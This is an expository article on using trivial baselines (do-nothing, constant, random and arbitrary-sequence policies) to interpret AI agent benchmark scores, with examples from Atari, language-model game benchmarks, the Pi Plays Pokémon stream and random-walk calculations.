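# Trivial programs and arbitrary action sequences as baselines for claims about agent competence

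## What is a trivial baseline?

A trivial baseline is a strategy too simple to have the competence that someone claims for a system. Researchers run it on the same test as the system and compare the two scores. Examples include a program that presses keys at random and one that returns an empty answer. The baseline's score is the floor of the test, which is the score a system can get without any of the skill in question. A score of 60% is much weaker evidence of skill when the floor is 55% than when it is zero, so readers need to know the floor to interpret the score.

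Trivial baselines can score high. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues found that in a few Atari games, none of the learning agents they tried beat a player that made no attempt to play.

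The idea behind the comparison is older than these tests. Its best-known statement comes from the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996), in the chapter *The Psychology of Thinking* of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969). Simon describes an ant walking home across a beach, leaving an irregular track as it climbs a dune at an angle and goes round a pebble. He attributes the irregularity to the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles, and another small creature with the same home might well leave much the same track. Simon treated this as an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by seeing whether a few simple properties are enough to account for the behaviour. He then made the same, more contentious, claim about human thinking. A trivial baseline applies Simon's test to a score by checking whether a trivial program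 or an arbitrary action sequence can match it.

### Agents, environments and policies

An agent is anything that chooses actions in an environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation, the agent returns an action, and the environment moves to a new state and may give a reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, write it as π(aₜ | hₜ), the probability of taking action aₜ given the history hₜ of observations, actions and rewards so far. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. Its score is usually the sum of its rewards, and a test result is normally the average score over many episodes.

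On the Atari platform that Bellemare and colleagues built, for instance, an observation is one screen of 160 by 210 pixels, and an action is one of 18 combinations of joystick and button. The reward is typically the change in the game's score. In their experiments, an episode ran from the reset until the game ended or five minutes had passed.

An environment is deterministic if the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state and reward. It is stochastic if chance plays a part. Chance can act during an episode, as in Li and colleagues' example of Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice on which the agent sometimes slides into a square it did not choose. It can also act before the episode starts, when the environment draws a new layout and then follows strict rules. Either kind of chance is a problem for a program that plays back a list of moves, because a list that worked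 in one episode meets a different situation in the next. Test designers sometimes remove the chance deliberately. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026), a set of 37 grid-world tasks, runs every submission on the same 25 episodes per task and difficulty level. This makes comparisons fair, but it also means that a list of moves that works on one of those episodes will work on it again.

An open-loop policy's actions depend only on the time step, so its author could write them all out before the episode begins. A closed-loop policy's actions can change in response to observations. Li and colleagues also call a policy open-loop if it makes a plan from the first observation and then carries it out without further feedback. The stricter definition, which allows no observations, is better for baselines because the first observation can be enough to solve a task.

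### The family of baselines

Trivial baselines differ in how much their builder has to supply. The null agent, which takes no action or returns an empty answer, needs nothing. A constant policy needs one legal action, which it repeats. A random policy needs the full list of legal actions and a source of randomness, and it draws each action with equal probability unless stated otherwise. An arbitrary sequence needs the list of actions and a string of symbols, such as the digits of pi, to map onto them. Unlike the random policy, it makes the same moves in every run.

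A memorised sequence looks just like an arbitrary one, but someone found it by search or by training a learning system, and kept it because it scored well. A short scripted program is a few lines of rules written by a person who understands the task. The rules may respond to observations, so the program can be closed-loop, like Simon's ant.

The important distinction among trivial baselines is whether the program contains information about the task. Memorised sequences and scripted programs do, while null agents, constant policies, random policies and arbitrary sequences do not. If a random policy does well, the cause must be the environment, the scoring rule or luck. If a memorised sequence does well, that is partly because of the search that found it. The result shows only that a program can do well on the test without observations, which is a weaker finding than that it can do well without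 knowledge of the task.

A trivial baseline can easily take in information about the task. Bellemare and colleagues included a constant policy among their baselines and reported, for each game, the highest score that any single action achieved. Picking the best of 18 actions after seeing their scores adds up to log₂ 18, or about 4.2, bits of information about the game to the baseline. That is a small amount, and it is welcome when the aim is a baseline that is hard to beat, but the same selection on a larger scale produces a different kind of baseline. Someone who tries a thousand arbitrary sequences and keeps the best one has a memorised sequence, however they describe it.

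Supplying more to a baseline does not always raise its score. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare deploying no agent with deploying one that acts at random. In Minecraft, they argue, the random agent would hardly affect anything and would do only slightly worse than no agent. But in some environments random actions can do great damage, which makes deploying no agent much better.

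### Ten doors

Suppose ten doors stand in a row. Each door opens with one of two keys, left or right, and a sign on the door shows which. The agent gets one try per door.

If the signs never change, the ten correct keys form a single list, and a program that plays back this list opens every door in every episode without access to the signs. The list is easy to find. If the environment reports which doors opened, two episodes are enough, because the program can try any list in the first and switch the keys that failed in the second. If the environment reports only whether all ten doors opened, the program may have to try as many as 1,024 lists. An arbitrary sequence, chosen without a search, opens between zero and ten doors, and the number is the same in every episode.

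Now suppose the environment resets each sign by a fair coin toss before every episode. An agent that reads the signs still opens all ten doors, but any fixed list has an even chance at each door, so it opens five on average and all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Searching for a better list no longer helps, because every list has the same odds.

Whether the floor is then high or low depends on how the test counts:

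| Scoring rule, with redrawn signs | Any fixed list | Agent that reads the signs |
|---|---|---|
| Doors opened | 5 on average | 10 |
| Pass if all ten open | 0.1% | 100% |
| Pass if at least five open | 62% | 100% |
| Doors opened before the first wrong key | 1 on average | 10 |

The doors, keys and programs are the same in all these rows. If the test also deducts two points for each wrong key, a random policy averages minus five, so the null agent, which scores zero, becomes the baseline to beat.

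The environment also affects how well a trivial baseline scores. If the left key is the right choice 70% of the time, a random policy still opens five doors on average, but a program that always uses the left key opens seven. Running more than one trivial baseline is useful because each picks up a different regularity. If instead all ten signs are visible from the entrance, a program that looks once, makes a plan and never looks again opens every door. That program would count as open-loop in the looser sense of Li and colleagues.

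*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence on the scoring rule with real systems. It gave AI agents ten psychology experiments to complete in a web browser, and also ran a program that presses a random valid key on every trial. It scored completion, accuracy, and whether the data showed the patterns typical of human participants, each from 0 to 1. The random program scored 1.000 on completion, while the best of the four inexpensive models in the main comparison scored 0.936 and a single run of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.960. The random program scored only 0.159 on accuracy and 0.184 on the human patterns, while the models averaged 0.345 and 0.490 in the sessions with enough data to measure.

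With the weights that Fernandez and colleagues chose (15% for completion), the random program's overall score works out at about 30 out of 100. Alibaba's Qwen3 model averaged 26.4, but it left most of the experiments unfinished, and it averaged 48.3 in the 41 sessions out of 100 that yielded enough data. Its lower overall score therefore doesn't show that it is worse than chance at psychology experiments. The comparison does show that finishing is no evidence of ability on this test, and Fernandez and colleagues interpret it the same way.

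A trivial policy can score well even in a complex environment. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a formal measure of machine intelligence, describes an environment with intricate links between actions and observations, but with the maximum reward at every step whatever the agent does. Every policy is optimal there, including doing nothing. The paper therefore treats a problem as hard if its simplest good solution is complex.

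Under that definition, a null agent or constant policy that scores well is enough to show that a simple good solution exists, because it is one. A memorised sequence that scores well is weaker evidence, because it may contain thousands of moves with no pattern, and the shortest program that produces it is then about as long as the sequence.

### The normalised score

Once the floor is known, the usual way to take it into account is to rescale:

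normalised score = (agent − baseline) / (reference − baseline)

Here "agent", "baseline" and "reference" stand for average scores on the same test, and the reference is a performance that counts as good. The normalised score is 0 if the agent matches the baseline, 1 if it matches the reference, and negative if it does worse than the baseline. *IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, describes a score of 0.5 as closing half the gap between baseline and reference. If the signs are redrawn and the baseline is a fair coin, an agent that opens eight of the ten doors on average has a raw score of 80% and a normalised score of (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6.

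Evaluations differ mainly in their choice of reference. IDA-Bench uses a theoretical optimum. Atari evaluations usually take a random policy as the baseline and a human player as the reference. Berseth also uses a random policy as the baseline, but his reference is a scripted solver for each task. The best configuration he tested covered 0.447 of the distance from baseline to reference.

The formula gives a misleading score if the baseline is the wrong zero. With signs that favour the left key, a program that always uses the left key scores (7 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.4 if the baseline is a random policy, and a reader could mistake this for partial skill. Using the strongest trivial baseline as the zero prevents this mistake. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar method, running 37 simple policies on each game and setting 0 at the worst score and 1 at the best, so an agent scored above 1 only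 if it beat them all. Marklund and colleagues object more generally to using random actions as the zero. Random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and could be ruinous in others, so a score of zero does not mark the same quality of performance everywhere.

The choice of reference also affects the score. Some of Berseth's solvers play less than optimally on tasks that involve chance, so scores above 1 can occur. Human reference scores depend on who played. Those that Bellemare and colleagues report come from a beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games, while other researchers have used professional game testers. For this reason, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives scores measured against the professionals a separate name.

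The gap between reference and baseline also has to be positive and reasonably wide. If the gap is only half a door, one extra door gained by luck raises the normalised score by 2. If the reference lies below the baseline, the sign flips and a worse agent gets a higher score. The Atari formula in the 2025 paper prevents the flip by dividing by the absolute value of the gap, but it gives a score of −1 to an agent that exactly matches a human who plays worse than chance.

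Averaging scores over many tasks also assumes that 0.5 on one task is worth as much as 0.5 on another. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged their normalised scores, one learning method looked far better than the rest, but its entire lead came from a single game, Zaxxon.

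## How well do random, constant and do-nothing players score in games?

Trivial players fail completely at some games and beat trained agents at others, and it is hard to guess which from how a game looks. Bellemare and colleagues provided the broadest early evidence by running the same trivial players on 55 Atari games and publishing every score.

### Trivial players on 55 Atari games

The study used three trivial players. Random picks a new action at random on every frame. Const always takes the same action, and Perturb holds one action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The Const and Perturb scores are for the best of 18 versions of each player in each game.

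The five trained agents used SARSA(λ), a standard method of learning by trial and error. Each encoded the game differently, four from the screen and one from the console's memory. Each agent trained on a game for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning, and the researchers averaged 30 such runs. For a few games they added a human beginner's average score over five episodes.

| Game | Random | Const | Perturb | Beginner | Best learner |
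|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 338 | 620 | 987 |
| Seaquest | 108 | 160 | 451 | 156 | 665 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 148 | 6,087 | 6,459 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 488 | 0 | 578 | – | 19,544 |
| Freeway | 0 | 21 | 22.5 | – | 19.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 | – | 8,804 |
| Video Pinball | 20,021 | 705 | 9,528 | – | 16,871 |

By the researchers' count, learning agents did better than the trivial players in 40 of the 55 games. This slightly overstates the learners' success, because one of the 40, Skiing, is a tie at zero, and the count uses the best of five learners for each game. The most successful single learner, BASS, beats every trivial player in only 31 games. Trivial players won three of the five games on which the researchers had tuned their learners: Beam Rider, Freeway and Space Invaders.

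In Asterix, holding one action scored slightly more than the human beginner. In Seaquest, Const matched the beginner and Perturb scored almost three times as much. Freeway shows how a constant action can score well. The player has to get a chicken across a road full of cars, so pushing steadily in one direction earns points even if some of the cars hit the chicken. Random play earns nothing because its moves cancel out. In Video Pinball, however, Random scored far more than Const and also beat every learner.

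No single trivial player was the strongest in all these games. Of the 15 games in which a trivial player beat every learner, Const had the top score in nine, Perturb in four and Random in two (Asteroids and Video Pinball). Random beat every learner only in those two games, so an evaluation with a random player as its only baseline would have missed the other 13.

Adding 5% random actions to Const, as Perturb does, nearly triples the score in Seaquest but almost halves it in Centipede. Losing one action in twenty should not halve the score, so the constant policy in Centipede probably owed part of its score to events happening in a particular order. Sticky actions, a later test setting in which the game sometimes repeats the previous action, add similar noise for every agent.

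### Winning by refusing to play

In Tennis, Double Dunk (a basketball game) and Journey Escape, the best policy in the comparison was to take no action. It scored zero, and every other policy scored below zero. The same happened with the ten doors once points were deducted for wrong keys.

Tennis is the clearest case. A random player lost by 24 points on average. Winning a point takes fairly elaborate behaviour, as Bellemare and colleagues note, but a player can easily avoid losing one by never serving, which delays the match indefinitely. The learners averaged between −0.1 and −0.2, which looks much more like the result of stalling than of playing tennis. They did not learn to avoid losses this way in Double Dunk and Journey Escape, where the best learner averaged −13.1 and −8,441 respectively.

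The Atari platform can end an episode after a set number of frames, a feature the researchers added because some players never serve. The time limit ends the match but leaves the score at zero, so a player that never serves still scores higher than one that plays and loses. Counting an unplayed match as a loss would remove this advantage.

### Random play as zero and a human as 100%

Scores of 19 in Freeway and 19,544 in Kung-Fu Master cannot be meaningfully averaged, so researchers need a common scale. Bellemare and colleagues first tried dividing each learner's score by the random player's. The resulting ratios were in the thousands in Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, but no learner's ratio exceeded 1 in Asteroids. Later Atari researchers settled on the normalised score, in which random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

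That solves the problem of units. But a reader of such a percentage cannot tell how much of it a trivial player would also get. The few games with a beginner's score are enough to show this:

| Game | Const | Perturb | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 109% | 15% | 211% |
| Seaquest | 108% | about 710% | about 1,160% |
| H.E.R.O. | −13% | −11% | 107% |
| Zaxxon | 0% | 0% | 410% |

The best learner scores above the human level in all four games. In H.E.R.O. and Zaxxon, the trivial players score little or nothing, so the learners' scores there reflect learning. In Asterix, a player that holds one action also scores above the human level, and in Seaquest, a player that mostly holds one action scores seven times that level.

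Using a stronger human than this beginner as the reference would lower all these percentages, but by the same factor for every agent within a game. The best trivial player's gain over random play would therefore still be 52% of the best learner's in Asterix and 62% in Seaquest.

The percentage scale works even less well for two sports games. In Boxing, the beginner, who sets the 100% mark, lost by two points, while the random player, who sets the zero mark, lost by one, so the 100% mark is below the zero mark. In Tennis, the best score in the study was a win by 2.8 points, from a planning program that could try out moves in a copy of the game. If random play is zero and this program is 100%, a player that refuses to serve scores 90%.

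Bellemare and colleagues also had doubts about using human scores as a reference, because people often play without trying to get the highest score and bring knowledge of the world that is hard to build into a general game-playing agent.

### Street Fighter: a narrow lead over chance

Some tests of language models on games include a random player. *Orak* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on twelve video games, including Street Fighter III. In that game's single-player mode, the player faces up to ten computer-controlled opponents of increasing strength, each in a best-of-three match, and is out after losing one match. The player scores ten points for each opponent beaten. Over 30 episodes, an agent that chose its actions uniformly at random scored an average of 10.0 points, equivalent to beating one opponent per episode.

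The interface probably explains part of this. The models choose from about 20 commands, such as "move closer" and "fireball", and the software turns each command into the right sequence of button presses. A human novice has to learn the sequence for a fireball, but a random agent, assuming it drew from the same list, performs one correctly whenever it picks that command.

The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, scored 0.0, which is worse than chance. It ignored the required output format, so the score doesn't measure how well it would fight. After Park and colleagues trained the same model on recorded games by stronger models, it scored 42.0 on unseen scenarios in Street Fighter, higher than any untrained model scored in the main test. They attribute most of the gains from this training to the model producing valid actions more reliably. When a system scores below a random policy, a likely cause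 is a fault in how it connects to the game, which is worth ruling out before drawing conclusions about skill.

Park and colleagues report that all the other models in this comparison surpassed the random agent, but the evidence for some of them is weak. Gemini-2.5-pro averaged 13.3, with a standard deviation of 11.5. Since scores come in steps of ten, these figures fit three episodes in which the model beat no opponents once and two opponents twice. An average over three episodes of random play has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the model's 3.3-point lead over the random agent could easily be luck.

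The top model, o3-mini, averaged 33.3, and its figures are consistent with three episodes of two, three and five wins. That lead is much more convincing, although three episodes are very few. GPT-5 averaged 19.5, about twice the random score, and its average is consistent with a run of 20 episodes. Three human novices averaged 20.0, with a spread consistent with zero, two and four wins.

The main results table omits the random agent, which appears only in the detailed Street Fighter results. The main table therefore gives Gemini-2.5-pro's score of 13.3 out of 100 without the random agent's score of 10 for comparison.

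Trivial players may also score above zero in Super Mario, another game in the set, because Mario runs to the right by himself and the score depends on how far he gets before he dies. The model chooses only how high he jumps. Llama-3.2-1B, which scored zero in eight of the twelve games, scored 18.7 in this one. The best model scored 38.0 and the human novices scored 100.

### CivMini: a perfect record that proves little

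In *RuleSmith* (2026), a paper on balancing game rules with the help of language models, two small models played CivMini, a two-sided strategy game on a 7-by-7 grid. The models were versions of InternVL3.5 with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Both won 100% of their games from either side against an opponent that chose uniformly at random among its legal actions.

This shows that the whole set-up plays better than chance, but it is weaker evidence about the models, because the set-up gave them a lot of help. Their prompts contained strategy guides with recommended actions for the current state of the game. If a model gave no legal action for a unit, the game engine made the unit attack if possible, otherwise gather resources, otherwise move.

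A short scripted program would therefore have played for a null agent that returned an empty answer every turn. That program attacks whenever it can and might well beat random play too. Running the null agent would show how much of the 100% the models themselves contribute.

A perfect record against the random player also makes it impossible to rank the two models, although the larger one is clearly stronger. Under rules tuned to give two copies of the larger model an even chance, the larger model beat the smaller one in 81 of 100 games from one side and 76 of 100 from the other. Stronger opponents were more informative than the random one. Against a scripted program with a few greedy rules, the models won between 54% and 78% of their games. Three human participants beat the smaller model in 55 of 60 games and the larger one in 48 of 60. Both models therefore play well above chance but well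 below these people, and a comparison with random play alone would not have shown that the people were better.

### Eurogames: random play against language models

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of opponents in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*. Eurogames are strategy board games in which players compete for shared resources and investments pay off over the whole match. The study covers ten three-player Eurogames and twelve language-model players, each combining a model with the software that runs it.

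A player's score is the share of opponents it finishes ahead of, with a tie counting as half. In a three-player match without ties, the winner scores 100%, second place 50% and last place 0%. Equally good players would average 50%, but a player without skill would not score the same. To find out what it would score, Zhang and colleagues ran a player that chose uniformly at random among the legal actions.

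They also ran two stronger programs. The first follows fixed scores for each kind of action, written separately for each game, and makes a random move 10% of the time. The second is a tree search guided by the same scores. Before each decision, it uses the game's own code to try out up to 1,024 continuations. Each of the three programs played 60 matches, six per game, always against two language-model players.

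| Game | Random | Scripted | Tree search | Best language-model player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splendor | 0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Azul | 0% | 8.3% | 75.0% | 79.2% |
| Brass: Birmingham | 8.3% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Wingspan | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| Ark Nova | 0% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 95.8% |
| Average of all ten | 0.8% | 10.0% | 44.6% | 75.6% |

The last column comes from a separate set of matches played only between language models, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. Each program's figure for a single game is also based on just twelve comparisons with an opponent.

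The random player averaged 0.8%, equivalent to finishing ahead of one opponent in 120 comparisons. This is a much weaker result than in Street Fighter, where random play reached half the score of a human novice. The rules probably explain the difference. A match takes many decisions (between 54 and 473 for the three players together, depending on the game) and early choices affect later ones, so lucky moves don't amount to a strategy. Waiting gains nothing either, because a player succeeds only by finishing ahead of others who are also collecting points.

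Beating random play at these games is therefore evidence of some competence, but not much. The scripted program gets half of its total from Splendor. It does as well there as an average language-model player, so a fixed list of preferences is enough for a middling result in that game.

The tree search is much too capable to count as a trivial baseline, and its use of the game's code gives it an advantage over the language models. It is useful here because it has no general knowledge and cannot read a rulebook. It finishes ahead of most of the language models in Azul and Brass: Birmingham, so search with a sensible scoring rule is enough to succeed at these games. It never finishes ahead of any other player in Wingspan and hardly ever does in Ark Nova, so the language models must be doing something in those two games that the search cannot do with 1,024 simulations.

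### Which games separate skill from chance?

When a trivial player beats a trained agent, the game may demand little or the agent may be weak. A much stronger player's score can show which. The study by Bellemare and colleagues includes two planning programs suited to this comparison. Both could save the state of a game, try out moves and go back, and they took about 15 seconds to choose each action. Ordinary players don't have these advantages, but the programs' scores show how much room the games leave for better play.

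Trivial players had beaten the learners in 15 games. In 12 of these, the better planner beat the trivial players, usually by a wide margin. It scored 38,725 to their 900 in Road Runner, for example, and 125,123 to their 16,527 in Centipede. The 12 include the games that a do-nothing player had won, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, where the planner scored 24 and 7,683. All 12 games can therefore distinguish skilled players from unskilled ones, but the trained agents of the time had too little skill for the difference to show. A score in one of these games is good evidence of skill once it is far above the best trivial player's.

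The other three games are Freeway, Berzerk and Private Eye. In Freeway, the better planner scored 0.4, against 21 for a player that holds one action. The planner looked at most five seconds ahead and seems rarely to have found a point in that time, so it had nothing to guide its choices. The constant player scores by pushing steadily in one direction, which doesn't require looking ahead. A Freeway score in the low twenties is therefore not evidence that an agent perceives the cars or plans its way between them.

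Montezuma's Revenge has the opposite problem. No trivial player averaged more than 0.3, so any substantial score would be impressive, but the best learner scored only 10.7 and the planners scored zero. Low scores from trivial players don't make a game a good test unless some of the agents being compared score well above them.

A game can separate good players from random ones and still be a poor way to rank the good ones. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly split the 48 language-model matches of each game into two random halves and compared the rankings from each half. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, averaged 0.69 in Ark Nova but only 0.18 in Splendor. Random play scores zero in both games, so both reveal a lack of skill equally well, but an evaluator needs many more than 48 matches to tell which of two competent agents is better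 at Splendor.

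## What can an arbitrary sequence of inputs achieve?

The Atari episodes that Bellemare and colleagues ran lasted at most five minutes, so they provide little evidence of how far arbitrary input can get when given more time. Better evidence comes from a livestream that has fed the digits of pi into a Pokémon game for years. The stream has produced a very powerful Pokémon but made almost no lasting progress through the game.

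### Pi Plays Pokémon Sapphire

Pokémon Sapphire is a role-playing game for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld console. The player walks from town to town, trains creatures called Pokémon by making them fight, and must beat eight gym leaders before the final battles. On 16 October 2021, the streamer armityle29 started a program that reads one digit of pi per second and presses the matching button. According to Bulbapedia's *Pi Plays Pokémon Sapphire*, the program presses START for 0 and 5, A (confirm) for 1 and 7, B (cancel) for 3 and 9, and down, left, right and up for 2, 4, 6 and 8 respectively.

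Pi's digits are an arbitrary sequence of inputs, because they have no connection with the game and the streamer did not pick pi for its results. In practice the sequence behaves much like a random policy. *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026) reproduces a picture of a random walk drawn from 100 billion of pi's digits.

The run's early milestones can be compared with a very fast human's. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists the world-record times for Pokémon Emerald, a later version of Sapphire with the same opening towns.

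| Place or event | Presses in the pi run | Time in the pi run | Human record pace (Emerald) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littleroot Town | 259 | 4 minutes | 57 seconds |
| Route 101 | 265,682 | 3 days | 2 min 44 s |
| Oldale Town | 1,538,532 | 18 days | 4 min 2 s |
| First battle with the rival | – | 2 years 7 months | 4 min 28 s |
| Petalburg Woods | under 86.5 million | about 3 years | 10 min 53 s |

By the time of the rival battle, the character's first Pokémon had grown into a Sceptile at level 83 or 85, depending on the source. It beat the rival's level 5 Torchic with a single attack, but Bailey reports in *Nearly 3 years after starting Pokemon Sapphire, the mathematical concept of Pi* that selecting an attack took about 12 minutes of aimless movement through menus. When Bailey wrote, the program had used 83,685,085 digits of pi and the Sceptile was at level 88. The character had left Littleroot,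 the starting town, several times but had always returned.

PC Gamer's *The mathematical constant of Pi is playing Pokémon on Twitch* described the same pattern at 86,452,000 digits. The character had gone as far as Petalburg Woods and then returned to Littleroot. Hedges (2025), in *x Plays Pokémon, for Almost-Every x*, gives the latest figures, which are more than 100 million presses and a level-90 Sceptile. Hedges also writes that the character has never left the starting area, which can't mean Littleroot, since Bulbapedia records its arrival in other places.

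### Why levels rise while the character goes nowhere

Walking through long grass sets off battles, and a fifth of all presses are A, which selects an attack. Each win adds experience points, which the program keeps even if it wanders back to Littleroot, whereas its progress across the map is lost when it retraces its steps. Levels therefore mostly measure how long the program has been running. A level-88 Sceptile helps in a fight, but it is hardly any evidence that whoever raised it can play.

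Progress through the story is better evidence, although it depends on how the evaluator measures it. Karten and colleagues divide the route from Littleroot to the first gym leader into 15 milestones, and Petalburg Woods is the 11th. If an evaluator recorded only the furthest point reached, the digits of pi would score about 70%. Karten and colleagues found that leading AI models without supporting software scored effectively 0% on the same route in Emerald. This doesn't show that the models play worse than pi, because pi had three years and the models did not. The furthest point reached never decreases, so an evaluator needs to limit time or button presses to distinguish skill from the effect of playing longer. Average human players finish all 15 milestones in 1 hour 22 minutes.

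The long wait for the rival battle also shows how uneven this kind of progress is. The first five milestones took more than two and a half years. If Sapphire imposes the same order as Emerald, the next six took only a few months, because one required event had been holding them all up.

### Language models and the help they get

Language models began playing Pokémon publicly in early 2025. They play through a harness, software that passes them the state of the game, stores their notes and carries out their moves. Most of the figures below come from *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a set of running notes on these attempts. Red and Blue are two versions of the original game, and FireRed is a remake. The first four runs date from 2025 and the others from 2026.

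| Model | Game | Result | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | 3 of 8 badges after over 200,000 actions | basic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | finished in 816 hours, about 106,500 actions | strong, extended during the run |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | finished in 406 hours, 36,801 actions | strong |
| o3 | Red | finished in 388 hours, about 18,000 actions | strong |
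| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | finished in 325 hours | light |
| GPT-5.5 | FireRed | finished in about 51 hours | strong |
| Claude Fable | FireRed | finished in just over 50 hours | screen images only |

The notes list an average human's time as 26 hours for Red and 30 for FireRed. A typical person would probably take longer. As a reader of *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) objected, the 26 hours come from keen players who finished the game and then logged their time on a website. The Fable result is also less certain than the others, because the only public record was two short edited videos and Fable may have seen earlier runs in its training data.

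Even a basic harness gives a model a lot of help. *Research Notes* (2025) describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on nearly the same harness. The harness coloured impassable squares red and passable ones cyan, and it gave the character's location, read directly from the game's memory. A navigation tool walked to any square the model picked, and a second model gave hints when the first seemed stuck. Without the colours, the models kept trying to walk through walls. Even with the colours, they typically spent 50 to 70 actions in the opening bedroom looking for the stairs in the wrong corner before finding them more or less by accident. Some of the early progress in these runs therefore came from something close to random movement.

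In Claude's later Pokemon runs, blind search failed as the puzzles got bigger. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Opus 4.6 couldn't recognise the floor switches in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders onto switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder to every square it could reach. The later puzzles had too many possibilities for that, and it was stuck there for months. Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026.

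Better vision is the most likely reason, but the developer had also changed the harness so that Opus 4.7 could zoom in on the screen, store screenshots and press more buttons per step. Nobody had tested the older models with these changes. The models were also trained on published walkthroughs of the game. Gemini's first run got further than an early Claude's because Gemini recalled that the way out of one city was behind a tree that the player could cut down.

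Karten and colleagues separated the model from the harness more carefully by running five models on one harness. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to beat the first gym leader, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so the choice of model matters. The harness matters too. Leading models that succeeded with it lost track of the game when they ran in general-purpose coding tools. It would be useful to add a random policy that chooses among the same harness's tools and destinations. The harness includes a pathfinding program, so random choices among these options should get much further than random button presses, and the result would show how much the pathfinding contributes.

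The pi run answers the narrower question of whether a model could have finished the game by luck. Bradshaw's post originally claimed that random input can finish Pokémon and had done so. Readers corrected this, one of them citing the pi stream, and Bradshaw accepted the correction. Every finished run in the table is therefore strong evidence that the model and harness together contain a lot of information about the game, but it doesn't show how much of that information is in each.

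### Ten steps to an exit

Whether blind input succeeds depends largely on what the environment does after a wrong move. Suppose a corridor has a wall at one end and an exit ten steps away. At each step, a walker moves forward or back with equal probability, but stays in place if it tries to move back at the wall.

Let dᵢ be the average number of moves it takes to get from position i to position i + 1 for the first time. At the wall, half of all moves succeed, so d₀ = 2. Anywhere else, the walker makes one move, and half the time it has gone back and must cover two steps instead of one:

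dᵢ = 1 + ½(dᵢ₋₁ + dᵢ), which gives dᵢ = dᵢ₋₁ + 2.

The ten steps therefore take 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 moves, which add up to 110.

Now suppose every wrong move sends the walker back to the wall. It then needs ten correct moves in a row. Let eₖ be the average number of moves until it first gets k in a row. It must first get k − 1 in a row and then make one more move, which fails half the time and forces it to start again:

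eₖ = eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½eₖ, which gives eₖ = 2eₖ₋₁ + 2.

Starting from e₀ = 0, this gives eₖ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2, and for ten steps the answer is 2,046. The difference grows quickly in longer corridors:

| Effect of a wrong move | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| The walker stays where it is | 20 | 40 |
| The walker goes back one step | 110 | 420 |
| The walker goes back one step, and 60% of moves are wrong | 800 | about 49,800 |
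| The walker goes back to the start | 2,046 | 2,097,150 |

Experience points in Pokémon follow the first row, because a wasted button press only loses time. Wandering between towns is closer to the second row. The last row resembles what happened to Claude in Mt. Moon, a cave maze. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* describes Claude deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint to get out. In a 2025 run, according to *Research Notes*, Claude used a digging move to return to the start of the cave more than 100 times. An agent that can reset its own progress may do worse than one that can't.

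One-way ledges explain at most part of the pi run's slow progress. The character needed about 265,000 presses just to get out of Littleroot, where there are no ledges. The path north from Littleroot to Oldale does have ledges, which the character can jump down towards Littleroot but can't climb. They bias the walk backwards, as in the third row, and even a modest bias adds many presses.

The controls are a more likely cause there. Only 40% of the presses are directions, and another 20% are START, which opens a menu. While the menu is open, direction presses move a cursor instead of the character. The player must also complete certain story events in order, with some backtracking. None of Bailey, PC Gamer and Bulbapedia attributes the returns to ledges, and an unbiased walk would often return anyway. Ledges probably slow each trip north, but most of the delay can arise without them.

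Errors do even more harm when there is an opponent, because a competent one exploits them. Tom Murphy's Elo World quantifies this for chess with a tournament for deliberately weak programs. It was published in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2019*, a volume of mostly humorous papers. Ordinary tournaments can't rate very weak players, because those players lose every game, so Murphy added dozens of programs of intermediate strength. A player that made random legal moves was rated 477. Under the rating formula, it should score about one point in 6,400 games against a player rated 2,000.

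### One sequence that explores every maze

A single fixed list of moves can lead through every room of any maze of a given size, if every passage works in both directions. Aleliunas, Karp, Lipton, Lovász and Rackoff proved this in *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems* (1979). Each maze has n connected rooms with d numbered exits per room, and an exit may lead back into the same room, which works like a wall. A universal traversal sequence is a list of exit numbers that leads through every room in every such maze, regardless of how the rooms are connected, how the exits are numbered or where the walk begins.

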